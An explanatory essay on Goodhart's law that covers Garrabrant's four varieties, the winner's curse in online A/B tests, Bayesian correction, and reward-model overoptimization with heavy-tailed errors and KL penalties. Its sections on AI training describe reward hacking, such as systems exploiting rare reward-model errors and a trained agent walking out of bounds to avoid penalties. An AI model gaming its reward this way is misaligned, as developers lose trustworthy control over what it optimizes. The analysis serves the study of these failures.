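# Which varieties of Goodhart's law shrink as measurement improves

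## Goodhart's law, its four varieties and what counts as better measurement

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people or machines optimize the measure. It comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the quantity of money, which was easier to manage. Each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting the money in an economy) whose relation to incomes, and so to inflation, had looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that the authorities had targeted.

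Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, said at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975 that a pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the version that most people now know in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which is about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a first-person encyclopedia entry, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart called his remark a humorous throwaway line that rested on limited observation. He left others to work out why the collapse happens and whether a better measure would prevent it.

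G is the goal, meaning what the person who sets the measure wants, and M is the proxy, the quantity that this person can observe and therefore optimizes. The divergence is the difference between the values of M and G after optimization. Optimization pressure is how hard someone optimizes M, for example the number of candidates from which they pick the top scorer.

### Four ways for a measure and a goal to come apart

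Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), that the law covers at least four mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave simple formal models of them. In Garrabrant's running example, a scout wants able basketball players (G) but has only their heights (M) to go by.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest variety. It occurs because selecting for a high value of the measure M also selects for the error in M. In the model, M is the goal G plus normally distributed noise. Candidates can score high through ability or luck, and those at the very top usually have some of both, so their ability falls predictably short of their score. Garrabrant observed that the best basketball player at the time was only 6′3″, and that a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably be worse.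 A scout who knows only the candidates' heights should still pick the tallest, because expected ability keeps rising with height.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) sums up the literature as finding that the gap between proxy and goal widens with pressure. The goal can still rise while the gap widens. Under pure regressional divergence, for example, harder selection inflates the scout's expectations further but also improves the team.

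Extremal Goodhart can make the team worse, because optimization reaches conditions where the usual relation between M and G no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, reached 8′11″ because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. Garrabrant also gives a geometric version, in which M and G follow a correlated normal distribution but no candidate exists outside a circle of radius n around the average. If we draw k candidates and keep the one with the highest M, the winner's M and G at first rise together as k grows. When k is enormous, the winner sits near the point on the circle where M = n and G = 0, which is only average ability. Without the circle, the reversal disappears but the regressional gap remains.

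Manheim and Garrabrant trace extremal divergence to two sources. The first, which they call model insufficiency, occurs when the scout learned the relation from too few observations or preferred a simple rule. A straight line may fit players between 5′10″ and 6′10″ very well because the curve is nearly straight there, and then miss badly at 7′6″. The second is a change of regime, in which the relation itself differs beyond some point a, so that G = M + x up to a and G = M + y above it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, which changes the link between measured wind and damage. More data can in principle correct the scout's straight line, but no amount of data from below the gauge's tolerance will show how it behaves above it. Likewise, records of healthy players contain nothing about the disease that caused Wadlow's height.

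Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises M by a route that does not raise G. A scout who issues thick-soled shoes raises the players' measured height without improving their play. Garrabrant's example swaps goal and proxy, with a person who wants to be taller noticing that height goes with basketball skill and taking up basketball. In his model G causes M, or some third thing causes both, and the intervention bypasses G. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish between intervening on a cause that M and G share, on a link in the chain between them, and on M directly, as when a teacher changes the grades. They add that this variety does not require anyone to be mistaken. A planner with a correct map of wind speeds can build so many windmills in one area that the windmills change the wind.

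Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent with other aims who changes its behaviour to score well on M. Aspiring professional players lie about their height, for example, but the 2018 formal model describes a subtler case in which nobody has to falsify a number. Let the scout's score be M = G + X, where X is everything in the score unrelated to ability, and let A be how much more or less than average a players' agent earns on a given client. The agent puts forward only those clients for whom A multiplied by X is large. In that pool, clients with positive X earn the agent more than average, and those with negative X earn the agent less. The scout picks the highest scores, which favours positive X, and so fills the team with the agent's most profitable clients. In a cruder version, the cobra effect, the reward itself gives an agent a reason to raise M by any available route. The name comes from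 the (perhaps apocryphal) story of a British bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed them.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest without proof that the four varieties tend to appear in a rough order as optimization power increases: regressional, then causal, then extremal, then adversarial. If this is right, a proxy that behaves well under mild optimization has been tested only for the regressional variety.

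### Selecting and intervening

Regressional and extremal divergence can arise from selection alone, as when the scout picks from an existing pool. Causal divergence requires an intervention that changes the candidates or their scores. Garrabrant uses this difference to tell them apart. If one only samples cases that already have a high M, instead of acting to raise M, causal divergence disappears. For example, picking the best of several algorithms by their results on test inputs carries no risk of causal Goodhart, because the choice does not change how any algorithm performs.

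False beliefs about causes still do damage under pure selection, but in a different way. Suppose height and ability were linked only because good childhood nutrition produced both. Among candidates who were equally well fed as children, height would not help the scout predict ability, and selecting on it would be selecting on noise. Manheim and Garrabrant count this as worsened regressional or extremal divergence.

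The distinction affects how to check a proxy. A correlation in old records is some evidence that selecting on M will work within the range of those records, but much weaker evidence about what happens when people try to raise M. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore calls for validating a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide.

### What "better measurement" can mean

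People who call for a better measure may have quite different improvements in mind. For the scout they would look like this:

- Less random error, or precision. Repeated readings of the same player agree more closely, under the conditions in which the scout checked the method.
- Coverage of more conditions. The scout checks how height relates to ability among very tall people too, and not only in the ordinary range.
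- Coverage of more qualities. The score takes in speed, skill and experience besides height.
- A closer causal link to the goal. The score rises mainly through things that also make a player better, such as practice.
- Greater difficulty of manipulation. The club's own doctor measures every candidate barefoot.

One of these can improve without the others. If the scout replaced the tape measure with a laser gauge accurate to a millimetre, only precision would improve. The gauge would still count thick soles as height, and it would still put Wadlow at the top of the list. Even the regressional gap would hardly shrink, because the noise in M = G + noise includes the tape's error but comes mostly from the parts of ability that height leaves out. Someone who wants to reduce the noise has to know which part of it is large.

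In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) considers a weighted sum of height, athleticism, mastery of skills and experience. He expects it to improve the prediction but remain a partial solution unless someone also finds a clear causal model of ability. He treats resistance to corruption as a separate requirement, to be addressed through secrecy, randomization and choosing the metric after the fact. Another of his examples shows why it is separate. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and starts to award part of the grade for the number of questions. Even if the teacher counts them without error, the students will now ask pointless questions.

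*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), whose second author is the Goodhart of the law, expresses the same point in algebra. The paper assumes that the historical data contain no manipulation. A statistician fits a prediction rule to these data and publishes it, and people then shift their recorded characteristics at a known cost. Suppose the rule uses a single characteristic with coefficient β, and a shift of size a costs (c/2)a². Each person weighs the gain βa against this cost and shifts by β/c, so the prediction overshoots by β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 4 the overshoot is 1, and doubling the cost of manipulation halves it. The formula for the overshoot does not include the random error in the historical outcomes.

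Cleaner data may even make the overshoot larger. Hennessy and Goodhart study regressions that shrink their coefficients to guard against noise. With less noise, a statistician would usually shrink them less, which raises β. A statistician who knows the manipulation costs can subtract the expected overshoot from every prediction. The predictions are then as accurate as they would have been without manipulation, but people still spend effort on manipulation that gains them nothing.

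### What the founding texts recommend

Garrabrant advises reducing regressional divergence by choosing proxies that correlate more tightly with the goal. A few months later, Manheim and Garrabrant write that this variety "cannot be avoided". Both statements can be true because a better proxy shrinks the gap without eliminating it. In M = G + noise, less noise means a smaller gap for any given amount of selection, but the gap is zero only when there is no noise, and then M is no longer a proxy. Garrabrant had already called this variety the most benign of the four and also the hardest to avoid. More selection can offset better measurement, so a scout who halves the noise and then searches a far larger pool can end up with a gap as large as before. This trade-off has an exact formula under normal noise.

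A Bayes estimate can also correct the scores by pulling extreme ones back towards typical values. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this removes the predictable disappointment without necessarily finding a better candidate, since M holds no more information than before. It can help, though. Suppose M equals G plus or minus 10, with even odds, while G varies only by about 1. Ranking on raw M in effect compares only the half of the candidates who drew the plus. With a Bayes estimate, we can infer which sign each candidate drew, remove the error and compare them all. The correction depends on the prior assumptions allowing for the truth, and the exact calculation is often intractable.

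Garrabrant does not recommend a tighter correlation for the other three varieties. For extremal divergence, he would optimize less hard. One method, quantilization, picks at random from the top fraction f of a pool that one trusts on average. If the average error in the pool is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f, so with an average error of half a point and a pick from the top tenth, it is at most five points. For causal divergence, he would select instead of intervening, or first check that M causes G. He has little to offer for adversarial divergence. Keeping the proxy secret may work with ordinary people but probably would not with a superintelligent adversary. His remaining idea is to pursue a very simple proxy so hard that adversaries have no room to add anything, though he says this is not a good plan.

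### Objections to the taxonomy

A forum reply, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, disputes that the regressional variety belongs under the law. Suppose height correlates imperfectly with ability, but average ability keeps rising with height across the whole range. Selecting on height then makes it no worse a measure than it already was, and no regularity collapses. The reply would reserve the name for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation already implies.

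This is historically correct. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others first discussed, and Goodhart's later account is about people who change their behaviour to meet a target, which is the adversarial variety. But a scout who takes the winner's score at face value will be too optimistic whatever the error is called, and without an estimate of how far the winner would ordinarily fall short of that score, nobody can tell whether something worse has happened.

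The same reply calls "adversarial" too broad and would separate incentives whose best-scoring outcome is wrong from incentives that are sound overall but bad locally. An example of the second is an agent in training that learned to walk out of bounds at once, because ending the episode at zero beat the risk of a negative score. Executives who inflate reported earnings may belong in a third group. Manheim replied in the comments that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed more work. He later took the view that every failure among several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. That weakens the case for treating the adversarial variety as a fourth mechanism. A practical approach would be to ask which of the other three routes the agent is using, and how much effort or money that takes.

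Later authors also use the words differently. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), "regressional" means that a correlation degrades under pressure, and "extremal" means that further optimization makes the true objective worse. These definitions are based on outcomes, while the 2017 and 2018 texts define the varieties by mechanism, so the same failure can have different labels in different papers. Others classify cases by how common very large errors are instead of using the four varieties. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak form of the law when errors are normally distributed and a strong form when large errors are common enough. In the strong form, M and G move in opposite directions among the top scores.

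### Reward models, best-of-n selection and KL divergence

Much of the recent evidence comes from the training of AI systems, where the proxy is often a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences. Developers typically show people pairs of answers from a language model, record which answer they prefer, and train the reward model to score that answer higher. They then use the score in place of human judgement to select a system's outputs or train the system. M is the score and G is what people would want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the typical failure in extremal terms: strong optimization moves the system towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score.

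The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n selection. The system produces n answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The number n directly sets the optimization pressure, and the underlying system does not change. Reinforcement learning changes the system itself, so that it produces high-scoring answers without selection, including some that it would almost never have given before. On Garrabrant's test, best-of-n cannot produce causal divergence, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a causal example that involves selection. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting on its score then yields longer answers that are no better. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, this is an ignored shared cause and counts as worsened regressional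 divergence. *Scaling Laws* expects causal and regressional divergence to behave alike in its experiments, so the label matters little there.

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence gives researchers a common scale for comparing how far selection and training move a system's outputs. For a new distribution P and an original distribution Q, it is the average of log(P/Q) over outputs drawn from P. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as P favours outputs that were rare under Q. For best-of-n selection with no tied scores, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, in natural logarithms. This is about 1.8 for best-of-16 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000, so roughly sixty times as many candidates move the outputs only about three times as far on this scale.

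## Online experiments: choosing winners by a noisy measurement

Many companies choose product changes much as best-of-n selection chooses answers, using scores from online controlled experiments, or A/B tests. A company shows a new version of a page to one random sample of users and the old version to another, then compares an average outcome, such as revenue per user, between the two groups. G is the effect the change would have if everyone received it, and M is the difference measured in the test.

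Because the company assigns users at random, M is right on average for any single change, but not for the changes the company launches because their M is high. The test does not alter the changes themselves, so this divergence is almost purely regressional.

### How far companies overstate their gains

Companies often add up the measured effects of everything a product group launched in a year and use the total to decide where to put money and staff. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, studied the error in such totals at Airbnb. Adding up only the experiments with statistically significant results inflates the total. Statisticians call the excess the winner's curse, and Lee and Shen proposed estimators that subtract its expected value.

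Kessler (2024), in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, estimated the total gain in an engagement metric from Amazon's 2023 A/B tests, assuming that all of them followed the same launch criteria. After each measured effect was discounted for noise, using the Bayesian correction explained below, the total was 41% of the plain sum of the measured effects, with a 95% interval of 39% to 43%. Across the twelve product groups, this share ranged from about 20% to about 58%. These figures depend on a model of how true effects vary, and Kessler does not compare them with a direct measurement of the launched changes' combined effect.

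Netflix used a method that relies less on a model. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, split the users of each of 123 past tests into several parts. They picked the winner using all parts but one, measured it on the remaining part, then rotated the parts. Luck that helped a change win in one set of users does not carry over to the others. Totals computed without this split were systematically higher than the held-out totals. Without the split, one proposed launch rule also ranked far above another, though the two were about equally good on the held-out data.

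Repeating small experiments with many more users is a direct way to test whether precision helps. In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) retested four popular design ideas, such as rounded buttons and a call-to-action button that stays on screen, in eight tests with a median of 2.4 million users. All eight effects were substantially smaller than earlier claims. Only two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction. Some of the ideas may work better under other conditions, but Kohavi and colleagues think it more likely that many of the earlier estimates came from tests with too few users.

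### The shortfall under normal noise

A simple model shows where the excess comes from. Suppose that the true effects of the candidates follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so that one unit is the typical size of a true effect. The test adds independent normal noise with variance v. M then has variance 1 + v, and G contributes a share 1/(1 + v) of it. The expected true effect of a candidate that scored m is therefore

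E[G | M = m] = m/(1 + v).

With v = 1, luck accounts for half of any high score, on average.

Let u be the number of users in each group, σ the standard deviation of the outcome among individual users, and τ the standard deviation of true effects among candidate changes. Then v = 2σ²/(uτ²), where the 2 appears because both groups' averages are noisy. Doubling the number of users halves v. In a simulation meant to resemble digital experiments, Chou and colleagues set σ to a thousand times τ, which makes v equal to 2 even with a million users per group.

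Suppose the company tests 100 candidates and keeps the top scorer. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × √(1 + v). Dividing that by 1 + v gives the winner's expected true effect. The user numbers below use the ratio from that simulation.

| Users per group | v | Winner's measured effect | Winner's true effect | Shortfall | Loss compared with the truly best candidate |
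|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 | 4.34 | 1.45 | 2.90 | 1.06 |
| 2 million | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 20 million | 0.1 | 2.63 | 2.39 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 200 million | 0.01 | 2.52 | 2.50 | 0.025 | 0.012 |

The shortfall is m − m/(1 + v), which equals v × m/(1 + v). This is v times the true value the company obtained, so it vanishes as v approaches zero. If all of Amazon's tests were equally noisy and true effects averaged zero, its figure of 41% would correspond to a v of about 1.4, which would fall between the top two rows of the table.

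Testing more candidates increases the shortfall, but slowly. The expected highest draw is 2.51 for 100 candidates and 3.85 for 10,000. With v = 1, testing a hundred times as many candidates raises the shortfall from 1.77 to 2.72, and the winner's true effect rises by the same amount. If the company instead halved v to 0.5, it would have to test about 80,000 candidates before the shortfall reached 1.77 again. The winner's true effect would then be 3.55, twice that of the winner from 100 candidates at v = 1.

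A company with a limited number of users must trade precision against the number of changes it tests. Suppose it has 200 million users, each of whom takes part in one test. It could test 10 changes with 10 million users per group, or 100 changes with a million per group. The winner's true effect would be almost the same, about 1.40 with 10 changes and 1.45 with 100, but the shortfall would be 0.28 with 10 changes and 2.90 with 100.

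Most companies launch every change that passes a threshold, not just a single winner. The threshold is often a measured effect of at least 1.96 standard errors (the standard error is the standard deviation of the noise in M). Kessler, following ideas in Lee and Shen's paper, gives a formula for the expected excess of measured effect over true effect among changes that pass. A change whose true effect is one standard error passes about 17% of the time, with an average measured effect of about 2.5 standard errors when it passes. A change with a true effect of 2.8 standard errors passes 80% of the time, and its effect is then overstated by about an eighth on average. At four standard errors, the excess is little more than 1%. Tests with too few users to detect a small effect reliably therefore exaggerate it most when they do detect it.

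Good decisions can produce a large total shortfall. In this model, any change with a positive measured effect has a positive expected true effect, so a company with no launch costs should launch every such change. Doing so increases the total gain and, since the shortfall is v times the gain, the total shortfall too. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) applies a fuller version of this reasoning to Netflix and concludes that, without costs, the usual significance thresholds are far from optimal for returns.

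### The optimizer's curse and the Bayesian correction

The same problem arises wherever someone ranks options by uncertain estimates, such as when a firm compares investment projects by expected profit. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the general case in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average.

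In Smith and Winkler's example, three options have estimates with a noise standard deviation of 1. If all three are truly worth zero, the top estimate still averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because the best option then has the top estimate more often. In 2007 Smith and Winkler corrected a simulation error that had made this decline look too fast. The corrected expected disappointment is 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart (the original paper had 0.22), 0.21 when they are 2 apart, and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. The chance of picking the best option rises from one in three when the true values are equal to 98% when they are 3 apart.

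Four times as many observations would halve the noise, so a separation of 1 unit of noise would become a separation of 2 units. The disappointment would fall from 0.54 of the old unit to 0.21 of the new one, about a fifth of its original size.

Smith and Winkler recommend the Bayesian correction that Demski and Garrabrant also discuss. The analyst combines each estimate with a prior, a distribution describing how large true effects usually are. If the prior has mean μ and variance 1, the corrected estimate is μ + (m − μ)/(1 + v), so noisier estimates move further towards μ. With μ = 0, this is the formula derived above. If the prior is correct, the corrected estimate of a winner is right on average, even though the winner was selected for its high score, because the correction already accounts for that score.

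When every candidate has the same prior and the same noise, the correction shrinks all the estimates in the same proportion, so their order stays the same. With unequal noise the order can change. Suppose one change scores 3 in a small test with v = 2 and another scores 2 in a large test with v = 0.25. Their corrected values are 1.0 and 1.6, so the company should prefer the second. Similarly, one Amazon product group's launches contributed 3.0% of the plain total and another's 2.6%, but after Kessler's correction their contributions were 0.6% and 1.1%. If launching costs money, a company may also decide not to launch anything because the corrected gain falls below the cost.

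*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the error in the winner's estimate from regret, the true value a company loses by not picking the best option. The last column of the table above shows regret. At v = 1, the company expects 3.55 and gets 1.77, while the best of the 100 candidates is worth 2.51. A perfect correction would lower the expectation to 1.77, but the company would still lose the 0.73 between its winner and the best candidate, which only a more precise test can recover.

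In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the uncorrected estimates had the lowest regret whenever the options really differed, because all the data went into finding the winner. Choosing the winner on one part of the data and estimating its effect on the rest gave less biased estimates when the options were similar. Such corrections also tend to make the estimate more variable, so a company may be unable to tell whether a new version beats a well-tested old one.

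### When the prior is wrong

A company has to estimate the prior, usually from its past tests. Kessler simulated wrong priors, using noise levels from Amazon's tests. The correction still reduced the size of the bias when very large true effects were more common than the company assumed. It did worse than the plain sum only when the company had understated the variance of true effects by a factor of more than four, and therefore shrank real gains too much.

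*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Meta in which the amount of shrinkage depends on the measured effect. Suppose the prior variance and the noise variance v are both 1. The standard correction halves every score, so a score of 2 becomes 1 and a score of 10 becomes 5. Under the paper's formula, the 2 becomes about 1.1 and the 10 becomes about 9.6. The formula shrinks the 10 so little because that score would be extremely unlikely if effects and noise were both as small as the company assumed, so the effect is probably real. This is sensible if the noise is normal and the prior is in doubt. But if the noise sometimes produced very large values, the formula would preserve the errors that a company most needs to remove.

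Even with a correct prior, a Bayesian estimate needs further adjustment for some kinds of selection. Mudd and colleagues distinguish testing many different changes, which requires no such adjustment, from testing one change many times. If a company repeatedly tests the same change to a recommender system and uses only the tests that passed, the estimate needs adjustment because the company has discarded the evidence against the change.

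### Assumptions behind the favourable result

The conclusion that more precise measurement removes the shortfall depends on the noise being normal and independent of the true effect. Normality is a fair assumption here because M is an average over many users, and such averages are usually close to normal. The result can fail when rare, very large errors survive in the score, as they can with reward models. The totals also depend on the tests being independent. Kessler, like Chou and colleagues, assumes that the effects of launched changes add up, which is wrong if two changes interact or do the same job.

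Independence is harder to defend when a company chooses winners by a substitute for its goal. Netflix's main goal might be long-term retention, which moves slowly, so it decides many tests on a quicker metric such as engagement. Highly engaged users are also more likely to stay. If chance puts more of them into the group seeing the new version, both metrics rise together, and the quick metric appears to predict the slow one even if the change affects neither. Chou and colleagues give clickbait as an example of a change that raises engagement without improving retention. In their simulation, with too few users per test, the plain method ranked a bad substitute metric above a good one. Adding more tests of the same size did not help, because the bias falls as each test gets more users, not as tests are added.

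Larger tests also don't close the gap between a substitute metric and the goal. Kohavi and colleagues found that even millions of users were too few to measure revenue per user within a practical time, so they used measures such as clicks and additions to the shopping cart instead. The formula of Chou and colleagues shows how much such a substitution can reduce the gain from testing. In their simulation, the true effects on the good substitute and on the goal have a correlation of 0.8. With a million users per group, launching whatever raises the substitute yields about 46% of the gain that a company would get if it knew each change's true effect on the goal. With unlimited users, it yields 80%.

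## Reward models with rare, large errors

An A/B test averages over many users, but a reward model gives each answer a single score, so nothing cancels out a large error in that score. If such errors are rare enough, they hardly affect the usual measures of accuracy.

Suppose that G follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy M equals G, except that it overrates one item in 10,000 by 10. The overrated items are a random sample, so on average they are no better than the rest. The error has a variance of about 0.01, so the correlation between M and G is about 0.995. But an overrated item scores about 10, while the best of 10,000 correctly scored items scores only about 3.85. If a pool of 10,000 items contains any overrated ones, one of them will almost certainly have the highest score. Such a pool contains at least one about 63% of the time.

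If a developer improves the proxy until it makes the same mistake on only one item in 100,000, the correlation rises to about 0.9995. The proxy's top-ranked item out of 10,000 is then overrated only about 10% of the time. Out of 100,000, it is overrated 63% of the time, as often as with the original proxy and a pool one-tenth the size.

The table shows the winner's average true value under both proxies and under a third proxy with normal noise of variance 0.01, the same variance as the first proxy's error.

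| Items in the pool | One in 10,000 overrated | One in 100,000 overrated | Normal noise, variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.8 |

The first and last proxies have the same correlation with G, yet with 100,000 items the first yields 1.5 and the last 4.4. The first column recovers to 2.5 with a million items because about a hundred of them are overrated, and the best of those is selected. This recovery depends on every mistake being the same size. If sizes varied widely, the selected item would usually be the one with the largest mistake, and its true value would be close to average.

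The mechanism here is regressional, because the errors occur at random and selection picks them out. But the regressional variety seemed mild because harder selection still improves the goal, and that doesn't hold here.

Ordinary checks are unlikely to reveal the problem, since a developer who examines 1,000 randomly chosen items has a 90% chance of seeing no overrated item. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general bound for goals with a limited range. If two reward models are equally informative except in the top fraction δ of their scores, the average true values that best-of-n selection obtains from them differ by at most nδ times the range of G. With a δ of one in 100,000, the difference stays small until n reaches the tens of thousands.

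### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart's law

El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang studied the general case in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Their measure is again M = G + error, with the error independent of G. They examine how the correlation between M and G among the top fraction α of scores changes as α shrinks. Under the weak form of the law, the correlation falls to about zero and further selection achieves nothing. Under the strong form, it becomes negative and further selection does harm.

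Which form applies depends mainly on how common very large errors are. With normal errors, the correlation among the top scores falls to zero, but extremely slowly, and the goal keeps rising. With exponentially distributed errors and a goal limited to values between 0 and 1, the goal rises to a plateau and stays there however much M increases. The strong form appears with heavy-tailed errors, where very large values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use a power law, in which the density of errors of size x falls as x^−β. The goal then first rises, then falls sharply, and ends at the average of the unselected pool.

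The correlation turns negative because power-law errors above a large value x exceed it by x/(β − 2) on average. Suppose β = 4 and we select every item that scores at least 2. Items with G = 0 need an error of at least 2 to be selected, and those selected score 3 on average. Items with G = 1 need an error of only 1, and those selected score 2.5 on average, so the worse items have higher average scores.

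From this analysis El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. Let ε be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal, which equals √(1/ρ² − 1) when the overall correlation is ρ. One should not select a fraction much smaller than ε:

| Overall correlation between M and G | Smallest fraction to select |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | top 49% (the formula gives 48%) |
| 0.99 | top 14% |
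| 0.99995 | top 1% |

For normal errors, the corresponding limit is roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)). At a correlation of 0.99, this is about one in 50 billion instead of one in seven.

The rule is cautious and does not hold in every heavy-tailed case. It was derived for a goal with a limited range and small errors. When the goal itself follows a power law, though with a thinner tail than the error, the trouble can start much later. In one of their calculations it began at about the top one in four million, while the rule predicted the top one in 256. The rule also concerns the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected items, which can turn negative well before selection stops helping. With the first proxy in the worked example, the rule would stop at the top 10%. The correlation turns negative at about the top 1.7%, but the average true value of the selected group keeps rising until about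 the top 0.1%.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) therefore considers the goal as well as the correlation. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the law benign when the correlation among the top scores vanishes but the goal still approaches its maximum, as it does under normal errors. They call it weak when the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong only when the goal falls to its minimum. The independent power-law error above is strong under the 2024 definition, because the correlation turns negative, but weak under the 2025 one, because the goal falls only to its average.

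### Why a KL penalty may fail to protect the goal

Developers who train a system against a reward model usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the trained system and the original one, hoping to keep the system's outputs close to those the reward model scores accurately. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this protection depends on the tail of the reward model's error distribution.

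The paper's first theorem states that if rewards are heavy-tailed under the original system, there are other distributions with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. The construction makes very high rewards a little more likely. Suppose the original system earns a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and a new system raises the probability of rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. Its average reward rises by about 15, and the KL divergence is about 0.15, compared with about 1.8 for best-of-16 selection. If the new system instead raises the probability of rewards above a million to one in 100,000, the average reward again rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. Under a normal distribution, high rewards are so improbable that the KL divergence needed for the same increase grows with t instead of shrinking.

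A further theorem extends the result to language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and receive a reward for the finished text. If the goal is light-tailed, a system with a KL divergence near zero can achieve hardly more of it than the original system did, so nearly all the gain in M is error. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for an arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more of the goal than before training.

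They also proved that if the error and the goal are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, then the goal value achieved by the best system under a KL penalty grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors also lead to different outcomes without the penalty. If a developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold and raises the threshold, the average goal value returns to its starting level when the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, but grows without limit when the error is independent of the goal and its tail is light enough.

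The heavy-tail theorem proves that harmful low-KL systems exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep rising under an ordinary penalty, which might let the goal rise too. They worry more about developers who hold KL divergence at a fixed target, because a system can then raise its reward by making rare errors more extreme while its ordinary answers get worse.

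Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* by creating heavy tails. They trained a small language model on a reward model's scores, raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power with their original sign kept. At the 8th power, a score of 2 becomes 256. A stronger reward model, not used in training, stood in for G. Under a KL penalty, its score first rose and then collapsed as the language model moved away from its original version. Under a Rényi penalty, which penalizes a large increase in the probability of any particular output more heavily, the score rose and levelled off.

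Raising scores to a power does not change the order of the answers, so best-of-n selection would have chosen the same winners at every power. Training also responds to the size of the scores, so an error that is harmless when a developer only picks the top answer can be harmful when the developer trains on the same scores. A developer could protect training by compressing the scores, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this is a mistake when the goal itself is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid enormous losses.

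### Errors that depend on the goal

Both the favourable theorem and the usual argument for normal noise assume that the error is independent of the goal. In practice, a reward model may be less reliable on bad answers than on good ones, or the reverse.

Kwa and colleagues give a simple case in which this matters. The goal value G is normal with variance 1. The error is zero, except on items with G between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every value of G, and its tail is light. But a score above 6 comes from an item with G above 6 about once in a billion draws, and from an ordinary item with a large error about once in 800. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected items approaches about 1 (the paper's footnote puts the limit at 0). If the errors were independent of G, that average would grow without limit.

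Selection can also give a worse outcome than no selection. Gui and colleagues show that if the error is normal but its spread depends on G, best-of-n selection eventually yields the value of G at which the spread is largest. When the spread is largest for poor answers, the selected answer is worse than a random pick. In one simulation where the goal fell in this way, the proxy still ordered pairs of answers correctly about 83% of the time. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a more extreme example, in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every value of the goal, but selection makes the goal infinitely bad because the error has a heavier tail for worse items.

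In Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, the goal is simply whether an answer is correct. Suppose that the scores of correct answers and of wrong answers are both normal, that correct answers score higher on average, and that wrong answers have the wider spread. For small n the higher average decides the winner, but for large n the wider spread does, and the chance of picking a correct answer goes to zero. The two sides draw level at roughly

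n* = exp(d²/(2s²)),

where d is the gap between the averages and s the difference between the standard deviations. If d is three times s, n* is about 90. If a better reward model doubles d and leaves s unchanged, n* rises to about 66 million. This is a far better return than in the worked example, where making the errors ten times rarer only made the safe pool ten times larger. A better average therefore buys much more when the errors are normal, though it still does not remove the crossover.

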